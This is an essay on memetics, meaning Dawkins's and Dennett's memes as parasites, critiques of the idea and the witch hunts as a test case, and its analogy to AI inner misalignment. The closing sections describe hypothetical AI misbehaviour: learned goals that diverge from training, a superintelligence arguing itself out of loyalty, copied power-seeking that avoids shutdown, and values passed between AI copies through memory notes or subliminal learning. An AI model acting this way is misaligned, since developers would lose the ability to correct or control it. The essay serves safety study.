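# Memes as parasites: the analogy with AI misalignment and with ideas spread by AI

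## What is a meme, and how can an idea spread at its host's expense?

A meme is a unit of culture, such as a tune, a belief or a practice, that passes from mind to mind by imitation or communication. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), decades before it came to mean a joke picture on the internet. He proposed that people copy ideas from one another roughly as cells copy genes, and that ideas therefore evolve. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Memes and the Exploitation of Imagination* (1990) that, as a result, an idea can spread while it harms the people who hold it. Some writers on AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, use this as an analogy for a trained system that ends up with goals its makers did not intend. Others use it to explain ideas that AI systems spread among people who get no benefit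 from them.

### Copying without genes

The first ten chapters of Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* explain living things by what helps their genes survive. In chapter 11 he turns to culture and complains that his fellow Darwinians explain it the same way, for example by treating tribal religion as a device for holding a hunting band together. He argues that a gene matters to evolution because it is a replicator, something that gets copied and whose own features affect how many copies are made. DNA happens to be the main replicator on this planet, but there could be others.

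Dennett says evolution needs variation, meaning a steady supply of different items. The items must give rise to copies of themselves, and some must leave more copies than others because their features suit their surroundings better. These conditions don't require the items to be alive or made of organic molecules.

Dawkins thought that culture might contain units that get copied, as genes do, and he called them memes. His examples are tunes, ideas, catch-phrases, fashions in clothes, and ways of making pots or building arches. When a scientist hears a good idea and mentions it in lectures and articles, for example, the idea spreads to colleagues' brains.

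According to Dawkins, successful replicators have longevity, fecundity and copying-fidelity. Longevity is how long a copy lasts. He thought this hardly mattered for any single copy, since the copy of "Auld Lang Syne" in his own head would die with him but the song would live on. He thought fecundity, the rate at which new copies appear, mattered much more. Fidelity is how closely a copy resembles its original. Dawkins admitted he was on "shaky ground" here, because scientists who pass an idea on usually change it. He replied that the meme is only the part of the idea shared by everyone who understands it. Many critics of memetics, the proposed science of memes, do not accept this reply.

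In notes for the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins added "Auld Lang Syne" as an example of selection among memes. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but almost everyone sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins suspected that the *s* and *k* sounds in "sake" carry across a noisy room, so a child who doesn't know the words picks up the wrong ones, sings them, and passes them on. Nobody prefers the longer line or benefits from singing it, so to explain its success one has to ask what helps people copy it, which is the meme's-eye view. This remains a guess, though Dawkins suggested testing it by having a few people start to sing "God saves our gracious Queen" to see whether others copy the added *s*.

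Commenting on a draft of the chapter, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey wrote that anyone who plants a fertile meme in his mind "literally" parasitizes his brain, much as a virus takes over the machinery of a cell. He meant this literally, since a belief in life after death exists physically, as a structure in millions of nervous systems. Dawkins quoted the remark with approval but was more cautious himself. He wrote that memes, like genes, have no aims, and that calling one "selfish" is shorthand for saying that its features tend to multiply it. In the 1989 notes he added that he was not sure human culture has what Darwinian evolution requires, and that his purpose had been "to cut the gene down to size".

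### Why copying success and merit can part

Dennett made a bolder argument. An idea persists only by getting into minds, though he allowed in passing that machines might one day do the selecting. There are only so many minds, and each has limited room and time, so ideas compete for them. The ideas that win have features that get them into minds, keep them there and lead their holders to pass them on. Those features may include truth or usefulness, but they need not. Dennett concluded that there is "no necessary connection" between a meme's power to replicate and its contribution to our good, however we judge that good. As an example, he described his humiliation at catching himself one day humming "It Takes Two to Tango", a tune he had never chosen, never admired and could not get rid of.

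A bad tune does little damage. The more troubling cases are memes that disable the criticism which would otherwise eliminate them. Dennett gives several:

- Faith discourages the kind of critical judgment by which a believer might decide that faith is a dangerous idea.
- A conspiracy theory comes with an answer to the complaint that nobody has found any evidence: of course not, the conspirators are that powerful.
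- A chain letter warns of the terrible fates of people who broke the chain, so a reader who doubts it may still copy it out to be safe.

The same list includes free speech and tolerance, which also weaken the forces that would suppress them, and Dennett plainly doesn't regard them as diseases. So an idea that protects itself from attack isn't necessarily bad. But its persistence is weak evidence of its merit, because it would have persisted even if it had none.

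In *Viruses of the Mind*, Dawkins (1991) discussed faith at length and with open hostility. He argued that if people accept that believing without evidence is a virtue, each missing piece of evidence becomes a reason for pride. He had earlier explained the doctrine of hell fire in a similar way, saying that it frightens people into observance. He doubted that any priesthood had been clever enough to design it for that purpose. These are sketches of a mechanism, and neither writer measured how much of anyone's religion it explains. A believer could fairly reply that people also keep their faith for consolation, for company or because arguments persuade them.

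Dennett says that most of the memes that spread do so, "if we are lucky", because we value them, and he lists cooperation, writing, education and *The Marriage of Figaro*. He says we put up with others, such as television advertising and grade point averages, and he counts some as plainly pernicious, including anti-semitism and the hijacking of airliners. Humans would not have survived without picking helpful ideas more often than chance would predict. The psychologist Stewart-Williams, in *The Case for Memetics*, puts the overlap between our interests and those of our memes at about 95 per cent, though this is a figure of speech rather than a measurement.

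So the meme's-eye view usually adds nothing to an explanation. If people accept a theorem because they have checked the proof, calling it a good replicator doesn't help explain why they accept it. Dennett agrees. He says the theory becomes interesting only where an idea's success at being copied doesn't match its merit, and that we have no reason to adopt the theory if it can't help us with those cases. Dawkins makes the same distinction with software. A useful program spreads because people try it and recommend it, whereas a computer virus spreads because it contains instructions to spread it. He compares science to the useful programs.

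### The ant and the fluke

Dennett (1999), in *The Evolution of Culture*, explains parasitic memes with the example of an ant that climbs a stalk of grass. The climb does the ant no good. It climbs because a tiny flatworm, the lancet fluke, has got into its brain and needs to reach the gut of a grazing animal, such as a sheep, to reproduce.

A land snail eats the fluke's eggs and later sheds larvae in balls of slime, which ants eat. *3D virtual histology at the host/parasite interface* (Martín-Vega, Garbout and colleagues, 2018) reports that usually one larva lodges in a cluster of nerves in the ant's head while the others wait in its abdomen. The team counted between 6 and 98 abdominal larvae in the ants they scanned. The scans also showed a brain larva's sucker pressed against the nerve tissue, though nobody yet knows how the larva alters the ant's behaviour. Gasque and Fredensborg (2023),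 in *Expression of trematode-induced zombie-ant behavior is strongly associated with temperature*, watched 1,264 infected ants in a Danish forest. The ants climbed plants and clamped their jaws on them in the cool of the morning and evening, when grazing animals are presumably about, and let go as the day warmed. An ant that had not been eaten could return to its nest and climb again another day. Letting go helps the fluke, which cannot live outside the ant and would die with it in the midday heat.

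Flukes understand none of this. Selection among past flukes produced the behaviour, and Dennett argues that selection among ideas could produce equally effective manipulation with equally little thought. He borrows a distinction from biology, which classifies hitchhikers by their effect on the host's fitness, meaning its success in leaving descendants. Parasites lower it, commensals leave it unchanged, and mutualists, such as the bacteria that help us digest food, raise it. The boundaries between the three are not sharp, and Dennett expects memes of all three kinds. People may therefore pass on something they have never noticed, or something they firmly oppose.

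Dennett argues that evolution left people open to ideas that spread at their expense because the ability to learn from others does more good than harm. A brain that resisted every bad idea would probably also miss most of the good ones. A child learns a whole language from its elders within a few years, and Dawkins observes that a brain built to absorb that much useful information can't easily keep out harmful information.

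The comparison is loose in one respect, because the fluke gains when a sheep eats the ant, whereas a meme generally needs its host alive and talking. Dawkins wrote in 1982 that a meme that made people run over cliffs would tend to disappear, although a famous martyrdom can win more converts than it loses in believers. In 1978 the preacher Jim Jones persuaded more than 900 followers to drink cyanide at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana, and their deaths ended the sect.

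### How much harm can a belief do and still spread?

Whether a belief can spread at its host's expense depends on how it passes between people. Dawkins contrasts vertical transmission, from parent to child (like Huntington's disease), with horizontal transmission between other people (like measles). A belief that spreads only vertically needs its holders to have children, so anything that lowers their fertility also reduces the number of future holders. A belief that can also spread horizontally depends less on its holders having children.

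Some invented numbers show by how much. Suppose that people without a certain belief exactly replace themselves in each generation, and that carriers of the belief raise 0.8 times as many children. All those children inherit the belief. Each of them, once grown, converts *b* people of the same age from outside, and the converts then have families at the carriers' lower rate. A hundred carriers leave 80 carrier children, who bring in 80*b* converts. While the belief is rare, and there is no shortage of outsiders to convert, its numbers multiply in each generation by

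0.8 × (1 + *b*).

The belief holds steady when this equals 1, which happens at *b* = 0.25.

| Converts per grown carrier (*b*) | Multiplier per generation | 100 carriers after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | about 11 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | about 66 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | about 619 |

Without converts, the belief loses a fifth of its carriers each generation. One convert for every four grown carriers keeps their number level, and one for every two makes it grow steadily, even though carriers still have fewer children than their neighbours. The fewer children carriers raise, the more converts the belief needs. If they raised only half as many as other people, each grown carrier would have to make more than one convert for the belief to grow.

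Dawkins's own example is celibacy. Genes for celibacy would disappear almost at once, because their carriers would have no children. But suppose, he says, that marriage takes up time and attention that a priest could otherwise spend on influencing his flock. Celibate priests might then recruit more boys to the priesthood than married ones would, and the rule of celibacy could outlast a rule that let priests marry. Since celibate priests have no children to inherit the practice, each must recruit more than one successor on average for it to grow. Dawkins offered this example for the sake of argument, and gave no evidence that marriage does reduce a priest's influence.

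### Whose interests?

The arithmetic measures only the belief's effect on the number of children, not whether the belief is bad for the people who hold it, and the word "parasite" makes it easy to confuse the two. Contraception is a practice that people learn from one another, and it may leave them with far fewer descendants. That could make it a parasite by the biologist's definition, yet the person who uses it may get exactly the life they wanted. Dawkins cites contraception as proof that our brains are independent enough to rebel against our genes, and he welcomes that independence.

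A meme can also harm its host while doing little harm to the host's genes. Stewart-Williams names smoking as a meme that survives despite being bad for us. Because smoking kills mostly in later life, it can shorten smokers' lives by decades while only slightly reducing their number of descendants. For this reason, Boudry and Hofhuis (2018), in *Parasites of the Mind*, reserve the term "parasite of the mind" for systems of false belief that work against the interests of the people who hold them, rather than applying it to every biologically maladaptive piece of culture.

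Their main case is the persecution of witches in early modern Europe, which Hofhuis and Boudry (2019) examine in detail in *‘Viral’ Hunts?*. Courts killed tens of thousands of people between 1430 and 1750. Judges believed that witches met in secret at sabbats, that they could fly there from distant towns, and that such a hidden crime justified torture. Together, these beliefs meant that each trial supplied suspects for the next. Around 1590, in the region of Trier in Germany, one tortured suspect named 60 accomplices, and the dead included Dietrich Flade, who had presided over witch trials himself. Despite much searching, historians have found no group that consistently profited. The damage is clear without counting descendants, but much of it fell on the accused and on whole towns. A judge who died naturally, still certain that he had fought the Devil, may have lost little by his belief,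 so the host is a less definite victim here than the ant is.

Judging memes by their effect on the person rather than on the person's genes is difficult, because memes help form the person. Dennett calls it a myth that an independent mind protects itself from foreign ideas. Our notions of truth, beauty and the good also came to us as memes, and he thinks we would be foolish to "side with" our genes against them. In *Memes*, a draft from 1998, Dennett says that new tastes can help or exploit preferences that are personal and "no longer genetic", and that what one person considers connoisseurship another considers addiction to trash. A contented priest may approve of his vow because of values he got from his training. Dennett has no general rule for whether to judge the vow by those values or by the ones the priest held as a boy, and expects us to settle such cases by "one local determination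 or another".

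## Is memetics sound science?

Few researchers who study the evolution of culture now work with memes. Chvaja (2020), in *Why Did Memetics Fail?*, could name only two well-known scholars who still did, Dennett and the psychologist Susan Blackmore. Dawkins and Dennett claimed that people copy ideas closely enough for selection to act on them, and that selection can then make ideas better at spreading whether or not they help the people who hold them. Critics have attacked both claims, though nobody disputes that bad ideas can spread. They also complain that memeticists never agreed on what a meme is and produced few results.

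### Do people copy ideas or rebuild them?

The anthropologist Dan Sperber (2000), in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, argued that a series of very similar items, each of which helped to cause the next, need not be a series of copies. In his example, which Blackmore (2018) recounts in *Gene and Meme*, people in a chain try to copy a meaningless scribble and a star with five points, drawn a little unevenly. The scribble is hard to copy and degenerates along the chain. The star drifts towards the familiar shape, because people recognise a star and already know how to draw one. Much of the likeness among later stars therefore comes from what each person knew beforehand.

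Sperber therefore sets three conditions for copying, which the anthropologist Robert Aunger summarises in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the book that contains Sperber's essay. The original must help to cause the copy, the two must be similar, and the information that makes the copy similar must come from the original. The star fails the last condition. Dawkins took the opposite lesson from the same drawings. An observer could work out the order in which people drew the scribbles but not the order of the stars, and Dawkins took this to mean that recognising a shape makes copying more faithful.

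The two men agree about what people would draw but disagree about where the stability comes from. This matters for parasitic ideas because, if our minds would rebuild a belief from a hint, its success depends more on our minds than on any feature of the belief that selection has refined.

Sperber, in *An Epidemiology of Representations*, thinks most communication works like the star. A speaker's words are only evidence of what she means, and her listener combines them with what he already knows to form his own thought. Someone who watches a cook make a soufflé wants to make a good soufflé, not to reproduce every gesture and defect. Ideas change as they spread, but culture stays recognisable because the changes tend towards certain forms, which Sperber calls cultural attractors. Supernatural beings, for example, often defy common sense in a striking way, by belonging to several species or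 being in two places at once. Atran (2001), in *The Trouble with Memes*, likewise holds that faithful transmission is the exception. He argues that ideas that suit the mind's specialised ways of processing information are the most likely to survive, and that children learn these ideas most easily.

Sperber puts a typical mutation rate for genes at about one per million copies, whereas people change a story almost every time they retell it. This difference seems to rule out any theory of selection among ideas. The anthropologist Francisco Gil-White (2008), in *Let the meme be (a meme)*, accepts that memes change at every step but denies that selection needs exact copies. He imagines that Bob has the most attractive serve in tennis and that other players try to imitate it. If watching Bob made them do something random, no improvement could build up. If they copied him perfectly, everyone would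 serve like Bob for ever. But if each player's copy is slightly off, a few of the copies will be better than Bob's serve, and other players will copy those next.

This can work even when copying usually makes the serve worse. Suppose, with made-up scores, that Bob's serve rates 50 and 100 players copy it. Their copies follow a bell curve with an average of 48 and a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 100 will typically rate about 2.5 points above the average, at 50.5, so it becomes the next model. If every round goes the same way, the average copy in the tenth round rates 52.5, which is better than Bob's original serve even though the average copy was worse than its model in every round. If the first copies had averaged 47, the best would typically have reached only 49.5, and progress would have almost stopped. Gil-White concludes that Sperber is right where copying errors are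 biased strongly enough toward worse versions, and that we can only learn from evidence which parts of culture are like that.

Gil-White's argument defends the Darwinian study of culture, but it gives much less support to the view of memes as parasites. The players in his example copy the serve that works best, so the changes that build up are useful to them, and he thinks only "some rather specialized kinds of memes" are selfish. He also accuses Dawkins, Dennett and Blackmore of unfairly changing the meaning of "replicator". Dawkins first said that evolution needs replicators, which copy themselves almost perfectly. Later all three applied the word to anything that evolves, however loosely people copy it.

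Only the part of a parasitic idea that makes people pass it on needs to survive retelling reasonably well. Writing can preserve that part easily, and people can copy a page without reading it. Aunger accepts that chain letters, photocopies and downloaded web pages meet all of Sperber's conditions, but he found no model of copying from brain to brain that met them.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry has since suggested a way to tell copying from rebuilding in such cases, as Blackmore (2024) reports in a revised *Gene and Meme*. Nothing has been copied if a message merely triggers something the receiver already had, as when one person's laugh sets off another's. But if the receiver uses existing knowledge to work out something new and surprising, that counts as copying, however roundabout the process. By that test, a reader who learns from a pamphlet that witches fly has acquired a meme, even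 though she needed to know what witches were to understand it.

### What counts as one meme?

Memeticists gave incompatible answers to the question of what a meme is. According to Chvaja's survey, Juan Delius placed memes in the connections between brain cells, or more exactly in the meanings stored there. Aunger later proposed that they were electrical states of brain cells. William Benzon thought that pots, knives and written words were the memes and that the ideas behind them were their effects. Derek Gatherer also preferred objects, because researchers can count them. Aaron Lynch thought that a memory of an earthquake was a meme if it came from the evening news, but not if the person had experienced the earthquake. Dawkins drew no line between a meme and its products in 1976, but in 1982 he put the meme in the brain and its products outside.

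The philosopher Mary Midgley made the related complaint that "thought is not granular" and that nobody gains by cutting it into units. Blackmore replies that a meme is whatever people imitate, large or small. The first four notes of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony are a meme because people pass them on as a unit, and so is the whole symphony. She also points out that Darwin worked out natural selection without knowing about genes. Gil-White adds that nobody needs to locate a meme in the brain to study how it competes. Two serves, for example, are rivals because a player starting a point must choose between them.

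These replies are adequate for everyday research. Historians can trace a rumour without deciding exactly what counts as part of it. But a definition this broad makes it trivially true that memes exist, and it can't show that they evolve for their own benefit. Aunger made this objection to Blackmore in 2000. He noted that two people who hold the same belief may have inherited a disposition to it, worked it out separately from similar experience, or learned it from tools and buildings left by earlier generations. Early geneticists could use the word "gene" before anyone had found one because nothing else explained inheritance. Aunger thought that memeticists, who face several rival explanations, must identify a meme and show how it is copied.

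### Can an idea have purposes of its own?

The philosopher Ruth Millikan raised a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on how memes are copied and what counts as one. Our genes built our ways of learning, which serve the genes' purposes and our own purposes as people. She wrote in 2004 that these ways of learning sometimes misfire, but that we have no reason to think the misfires "systematically produce memes with purposes of a different kind". A tune that sticks in someone's head may just be an accident of how memory works. Boudry and Hofhuis call this Millikan's challenge and say that talk of cultural parasites is "vacuous" unless somebody meets it. They also reject what they call panmemetics, the view that all of culture is made up of selfish agents.

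In *Comment on Boudry*, Dennett (2018) admitted that he had never answered Millikan directly, and then answered her using the example of the lancet fluke. He argued that selection among flukes produced the infected ant's climb, so the climb is more than a misfire of the ant's nervous system, and that a meme could come to exploit its host in the same mindless way. Biologists can watch infected ants and find the fluke in their heads, but Dennett's reply shows only that a cultural equivalent is possible. To meet Millikan's challenge, someone has to find a belief with features that persisted because they helped it spread, even though they benefited nobody.

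### The witch hunts as a test case

Hofhuis and Boudry offer the European witch hunts as such a case, because belief in sabbats and night flight, together with torture, let each trial produce suspects for the next. Lawyers classed witchcraft as an exceptional crime, exempt from the normal limits on torture, and confessions under torture then seemed to confirm that sabbats were real.

For selection to have built this system, beliefs must have varied, and some versions must have spread further because of their effects. Hofhuis and Boudry find signs of both. In the province of Holland, people who believed in the sabbat at all tended to picture a modest dance nearby with a few witches, and trials there rarely went beyond a few executions. At Wiesensteig in Germany in 1562, reports of a sabbat with dozens of witches led to 62 executions, and the news prompted large hunts elsewhere. Inquisitors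 around Trier had earlier been content with up to 20 names from a suspect, but they began to accept far more, and they took a boy's stories of the sabbat seriously. News sheets and sermons spread word of the trials across Germany, and Peter Binsfeld, a bishop who had taken part in them, wrote a handbook for persecutors. Trier never repeated a hunt on that scale, but its methods helped to set off mass trials in Bamberg, Würzburg and other cities.

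Heinrich Kramer, the most obvious candidate for a persecutor clever enough to have designed all this, probably did not. He was a friar who published the *Hammer of Witches* in 1487 to encourage more trials. The book mentions the sabbat only in passing, although versions of it already existed, and a long lull in the hunts followed. Hofhuis and Boudry suspect that Kramer did not know how useful the sabbat would be to his cause.

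Hofhuis and Boudry also consider whether anyone gained from the witch hunts. Earlier historians proposed that the hunts helped men keep women down, but about a quarter of the victims were men, and women often made the accusations. The persecutors rarely received the victims' property, and trials were expensive. Some anthropologists thought that hunting witches relieved tension and so strengthened the community, but the large hunts made tensions worse. The hunts also didn't help one town outcompete another, since large hunts seldom happened twice in the same place and witch-hunting rose and declined too quickly. Hofhuis and Boudry accept that some individuals profited or settled scores, but they deny that such gains explain the scale of the trials or the form of the beliefs.

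Midgley had cited the same witch hunts against memetics years earlier. She wrote that talk of memes fails to give us "any kind of explanation" and that historians should study people's motives instead. Hofhuis and Boudry agree that motives matter. The judges sincerely feared the Devil, and without that fear there would have been no trials. But fear more easily explains why a judge tortured a suspect than why the large sabbat, the night flight and the weak standards of proof combined and spread together. Midgley is right that a memetic account without the fear would explain nothing.

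The mechanism is plausible because the historical record shows that beliefs differed from place to place, that large hunts attracted publicity, and that later persecutors learned from earlier ones. But nobody has listed which beliefs each town held and tested whether they predict the size of its hunts after accounting for differences in courts, harvests and religious conflict. The trials could also have shaped the beliefs, since a court that tortures freely will collect more elaborate stories about sabbats. Hofhuis and Boudry themselves describe a loop in which beliefs and trials reinforced each other, and the historian Brian Levack had already described part of that loop without mentioning memes.

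Sperber's attractors are another possible explanation. Christians had told stories about the secret night-time orgies of heretics long before the witch hunts, so the sabbat may have spread partly because frightened people find such stories easy to imagine and hard to forget. Hofhuis and Boudry rule out chance because they think the beliefs were too well suited to causing trials, but they judge this with hindsight, from a case they chose because it looked parasitic. Their study is the best answer to Millikan so far because it gives her a detailed candidate, though comparing many towns would be a stronger test.

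### A rival with results

While memeticists debated what memes were, other researchers developed gene-culture coevolution, the study of how genes and culture shape each other. Its founders, among them Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, treated the ability to learn from others as a biological adaptation instead of looking for a cultural gene. They used mathematical models to work out when this ability is useful. The models suggested that people should tend to copy the successful or the majority. In laboratory experiments, participants copied people who were more successful when they knew who those people were, and chose the more common strategy when everyone did equally well. The theory also explains why many adults can digest milk. A gene that lets them do so is now more common where people took up cattle farming early, because this cultural practice made the gene useful.

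Chvaja thinks memeticists fell behind because they began with a general idea of replicators and then went looking for one. Dawkins had built on the biologist George Williams's argument that the gene is the unit of selection, and his followers inherited the belief that evolution requires such units. Biologists, by contrast, had evidence of heredity from Mendel's peas long before they identified DNA as its material. Memeticists also insisted that a meme's success was separate from its host's reproductive success, but they didn't say when the two would diverge. Their theory therefore allowed a practice to spread in any environment, whether it helped or harmed its host, which left experimenters little to test.

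Chvaja measures a theory's success by how many scientists use it, and he says that this does not settle its quality. He suggests that memetics suffered because its advocates often published in popular books without peer review. Gene-culture researchers accept that culture can be harmful. Richerson and Boyd, for example, mention witch trials as a practice that spread despite reducing people's biological fitness. The two groups disagree about how common such cases are and whether a theory of culture should start from them.

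The *Journal of Memetics* ran from 1997 to 2005 and closed because it received too few good submissions. Chvaja says that it published only 41 original studies. He also says that the Web of Science, a database of scholarly journals, indexed 41 articles using the word "memetics" between 1986 and 2004, so one of the two counts may be a mistake. In the journal's last issue, Bruce Edmonds called memetics a "short-lived fad" that had done more to confuse people than to inform them. Tim Tyler, who defends memetics, objects that Edmonds's only empirical evidence was a single graph of citations. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that memetics had produced results.

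### What the defenders now claim

Blackmore has continued to defend memetics as a distinct theory. In about 2004, she wrote in *Why is there still no science of memes?* that work in robotics, neuroscience and animal behaviour had confirmed several of its key predictions. Twenty years later, she replied to Chvaja that critics had worried about units far more than memeticists had. His survey is evidence against this, because it includes several memeticists who argued over where memes are located.

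Her stronger argument is about who benefits from culture. Gene-culture theorists treat culture as an adaptation that ultimately serves genes. Blackmore holds that memes escaped the control of genes once our ancestors could imitate well, and that language began as a parasite and only later came to benefit its human hosts. She thinks the demands of imitation drove the growth of the human brain. Chvaja objects that she does not say under what conditions this should happen, so it is unclear how to test the claim. After a meeting in 2019, Blackmore herself asked whether any prediction could separate memetics from ordinary cultural evolution theory, and wrote: "If they are the same, I might as well give up on memetics!"

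Dennett gave up on a science of memetics but still found the memetic point of view useful. In 2018 he wrote that such a science "is not something to strive for", and compared memes to predators, which biologists find a useful concept without having founded a field of "predatorology". His example was Einstein's E=mc². Physicists use the equation because it is correct, and memes add nothing to that explanation. But people also print it on T-shirts, which nobody does with Newton's F=ma, and most of those who recognise it have only the vaguest idea what it means. Dennett thought that explaining why people copy an equation they don't understand requires psychology, sociology and anthropology rather than physics.

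## What does the analogy say about inner misalignment?

Dennett reserved the meme's-eye view for ideas whose success at being copied doesn't match their merit. Machine learning can produce a similar-looking mismatch when a system scores well throughout training but turns out to pursue something its makers never wanted. Several writers on AI safety have used memes to explain or illustrate this, but they don't all mean the same thing by the comparison, so their arguments need separate tests.

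### What a system is trained for and what it pursues

Developers of a modern AI system choose a training objective, which measures how well the system is doing, rather than writing its individual rules. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that the resulting system need not have a goal, just as a bottle cap has no goal even though somebody designed it to keep water in. The paper reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possible actions or plans and picks those that score well by a standard represented inside it.

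Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two objectives that are present if training produces an optimizer. The training objective, or "base objective", is what the learning algorithm rewards. The learned objective, or "mesa-objective", is what the trained system itself optimizes for. Developers never specify the learned objective; it is one that led to good scores during training. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the two objectives. Developers can also fail at an earlier step, by choosing a training objective that doesn't capture what they want. This is a problem of outer alignment.

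In their example, an agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a point for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same points. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may navigate expertly to the red objects instead of the doors.

They also use evolution as an illustration. Natural selection favoured organisms that passed on their genes, and it produced human brains with goals of their own. People seldom care how common their gene variants are, and some decide not to have children. A footnote calls this no more than an "evocative analogy" and warns that it won't survive intense scrutiny. It contains no memes. Writers who add memes put them in different places:

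| Version of the analogy | In the place of the gene | Host | Meme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes turn the host against its maker | The developers, with the desires and beliefs they build in | A superintelligent AI | Ideas, especially philosophical ones, that undo its loyalty |
| Memes carry goals inside the AI | The AI's design and training | The AI | Ideas it already holds or meets in use |
| Misalignment passes between AIs | Each AI's training objective | Each AI in a group | A trait or habit that one AI takes over from another |

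### Memes that turn a mind against its maker

On 31 December 2003 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked the SL4 mailing list why people are not "faithful servants of our genes". Dai later republished the message as *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*. It treats genes, half in jest, as designers who hoped that the brains they built would stay friendly to them. In this account, the genes tried to ensure this with built-in desires and with a set of beliefs, learned in childhood, that justified serving them. The best set that evolution could find was based on a God who wants people to be fertile.

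Dai argued that both defences were failing. Birth control lets people satisfy the desires without having children. The printing press and later media allowed parasitic memes to evolve faster than genes and their protective beliefs could respond, and birth rates in whole societies fell below replacement level. From this, Dai concluded that a superintelligence would easily get round any desires or limits people built into it, and that it might find our reasons for being friendly to humans as silly as many people now find the command to fill the earth.

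The message ended by suggesting that the makers of a superintelligence could try to keep it free of memes, since Dai thought that, unlike a human being, it wouldn't need them to function. They could build only one. If there were several, they could stop them from talking to each other, particularly about philosophy, and if one system contained several agents, they could make its internal channels unfit for carrying memes. Dai now thinks that the message has aged well except for this last paragraph. The suggestion fits current practice poorly, because today's language models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, which is where most of our memes are, and developers increasingly have them work together by exchanging messages.

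Readers of the republished message disputed its account of falling fertility. One blamed crowding and cited John Calhoun's experiments, in which rats and mice kept at high densities had fewer surviving young. Another doubted those experiments, and a third replied that hunter-gatherers, with whole families in one room, had less privacy than people in Tokyo do. Someone suggested that television had spread the appeal of city life, which would still be an explanation involving memes, but others thought people move to cities for jobs and services. These objections don't rule out a role for memes, but the falling birth rate alone is not enough to show that parasitic ideas overcame the genes' defences.

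Only half of Dai's argument depends on memes, namely the loss of the beliefs that justified loyalty. The other half is that contraception separates sex from children, much as the new maze separates doors from redness, and this would defeat a built-in desire even without hostile ideas. The victim also differs, since a parasitic meme harms its host, but here the harm falls on whoever made the host. An AI that argued itself out of its loyalty might lose nothing, while its developers, and perhaps everyone else, would be harmed.

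### Memes as a ship's crew

Since 2020 some people in AI safety have discussed a more sweeping idea, that memes direct a person as a crew directs a sailing ship. Knowing whether pirates or merchants are aboard helps more in predicting where the ship will go than knowing the size of its hold. The hull still matters, because a roomy ship is more likely to attract merchants, but soldiers may later capture it. On this view, a person's genes, age and diet are like the hull, and the ideas the person has encountered, and the order in which they displaced one another, explain most of what the person does.

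If the same is true of an AI, training builds the system, but the ideas it picks up may determine what it pursues. The AI might then have no stable goal to align, because its goal would change with the ideas it held. Developers also couldn't fully check the AI in advance, because they deploy such systems to learn things, and in use the systems will encounter ideas that weren't in their training. Success with today's systems might not carry over to more complex ones, because a system too simple to hold a complicated ideology can't be corrupted by one.

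The comparison makes memes look cleverer than they are. Unlike sailors, who can read a chart and plan a voyage, a meme has no picture of the world, and the mind that holds it does any planning. An ordinary language model also has a protection that people lack, because a conversation doesn't alter its parameters. An idea it picks up in one conversation is gone when the next one starts, unless the system keeps some kind of memory. The warning about new ideas picked up during use is still sensible, and it applies most to systems with memory.

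### Misalignment that passes between AIs

Farlow, Rush and Ceruti, who said they were not AI safety experts, wrote a series of posts called *Machines vs Memes* at the 2022 AI Safety Camp. They propose a "memetic objective" in addition to the training objective and the learned one. In humans, they say, the training objective corresponds to the spread of genes, the learned objective to a person's own survival and reproduction, and the memetic objective to the spread of memes, which may help or hinder the other two. For example, a religion that discourages contraception helps the genes spread. They also expect AI systems to absorb human culture from their data and perhaps develop a culture of their own.

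"Objective" is a misleading word for a meme's spread. Hubinger and colleagues describe a learned objective as a standard that a system uses when it chooses what to do. No person or machine has to use a meme's spread as a standard for anything. Spread is only the direction in which selection pushes, if there is any selection, and a meme is like the bottle cap in this respect.

The series ends with a model of how a taste for power might spread. Farlow and colleagues imagine an observer watching two other agents. One of them seeks power, which they define as choosing actions that keep more options open, and the other doesn't. The model makes several assumptions:

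- The agents share an environment and can take the same actions.
- The observer pays attention to the others, remembers what they did and is able to imitate it.
- The observer can match the situations it saw to situations of its own.
- It copies what it expects to earn reward by its own standards, not by those of the agent it is watching.

One argument is that an observer is more likely to find behaviour it can copy in a power-seeker, because a power-seeker has more courses of action available. The copied behaviour will tend to avoid dead ends such as being switched off. That behaviour could then outlast the agent that introduced it.

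This argument is theoretical, and it has a gap. Having more options doesn't mean displaying more behaviour, because a power-seeker still does one thing at a time and an observer can copy only what it sees. The central step also leaves out reward, which determines what the observer will copy. If keeping options open does earn the observer more reward, the habit is useful to it, as a good tennis serve is to the players who copy it, and the observer might well have learned it without copying.

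Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a more specific route, in which one copy of an AI could write notes in a long-term memory that shift the values of later copies. Values about long-term influence would be especially likely to spread this way, because an AI that held them would have a reason to pass them on. The post calls the risk "currently speculative". One commenter expected selection among written memories to be weaker and more benign than selection in training, and so thought that an AI that came out of training without a desire for power would be unlikely to acquire one later.

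### Traits hidden in numbers

Researchers have since found that traits do pass between models, in a way that *Machines vs Memes* didn't predict. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pick up a preference from another model's output even when that output is unrelated to the preference. They called this subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with openly available models. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers and used 10,000 of the rest to train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction. Then they asked the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each. When the chosen animal was the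 wolf, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9 per cent to as much as 50.4 per cent.

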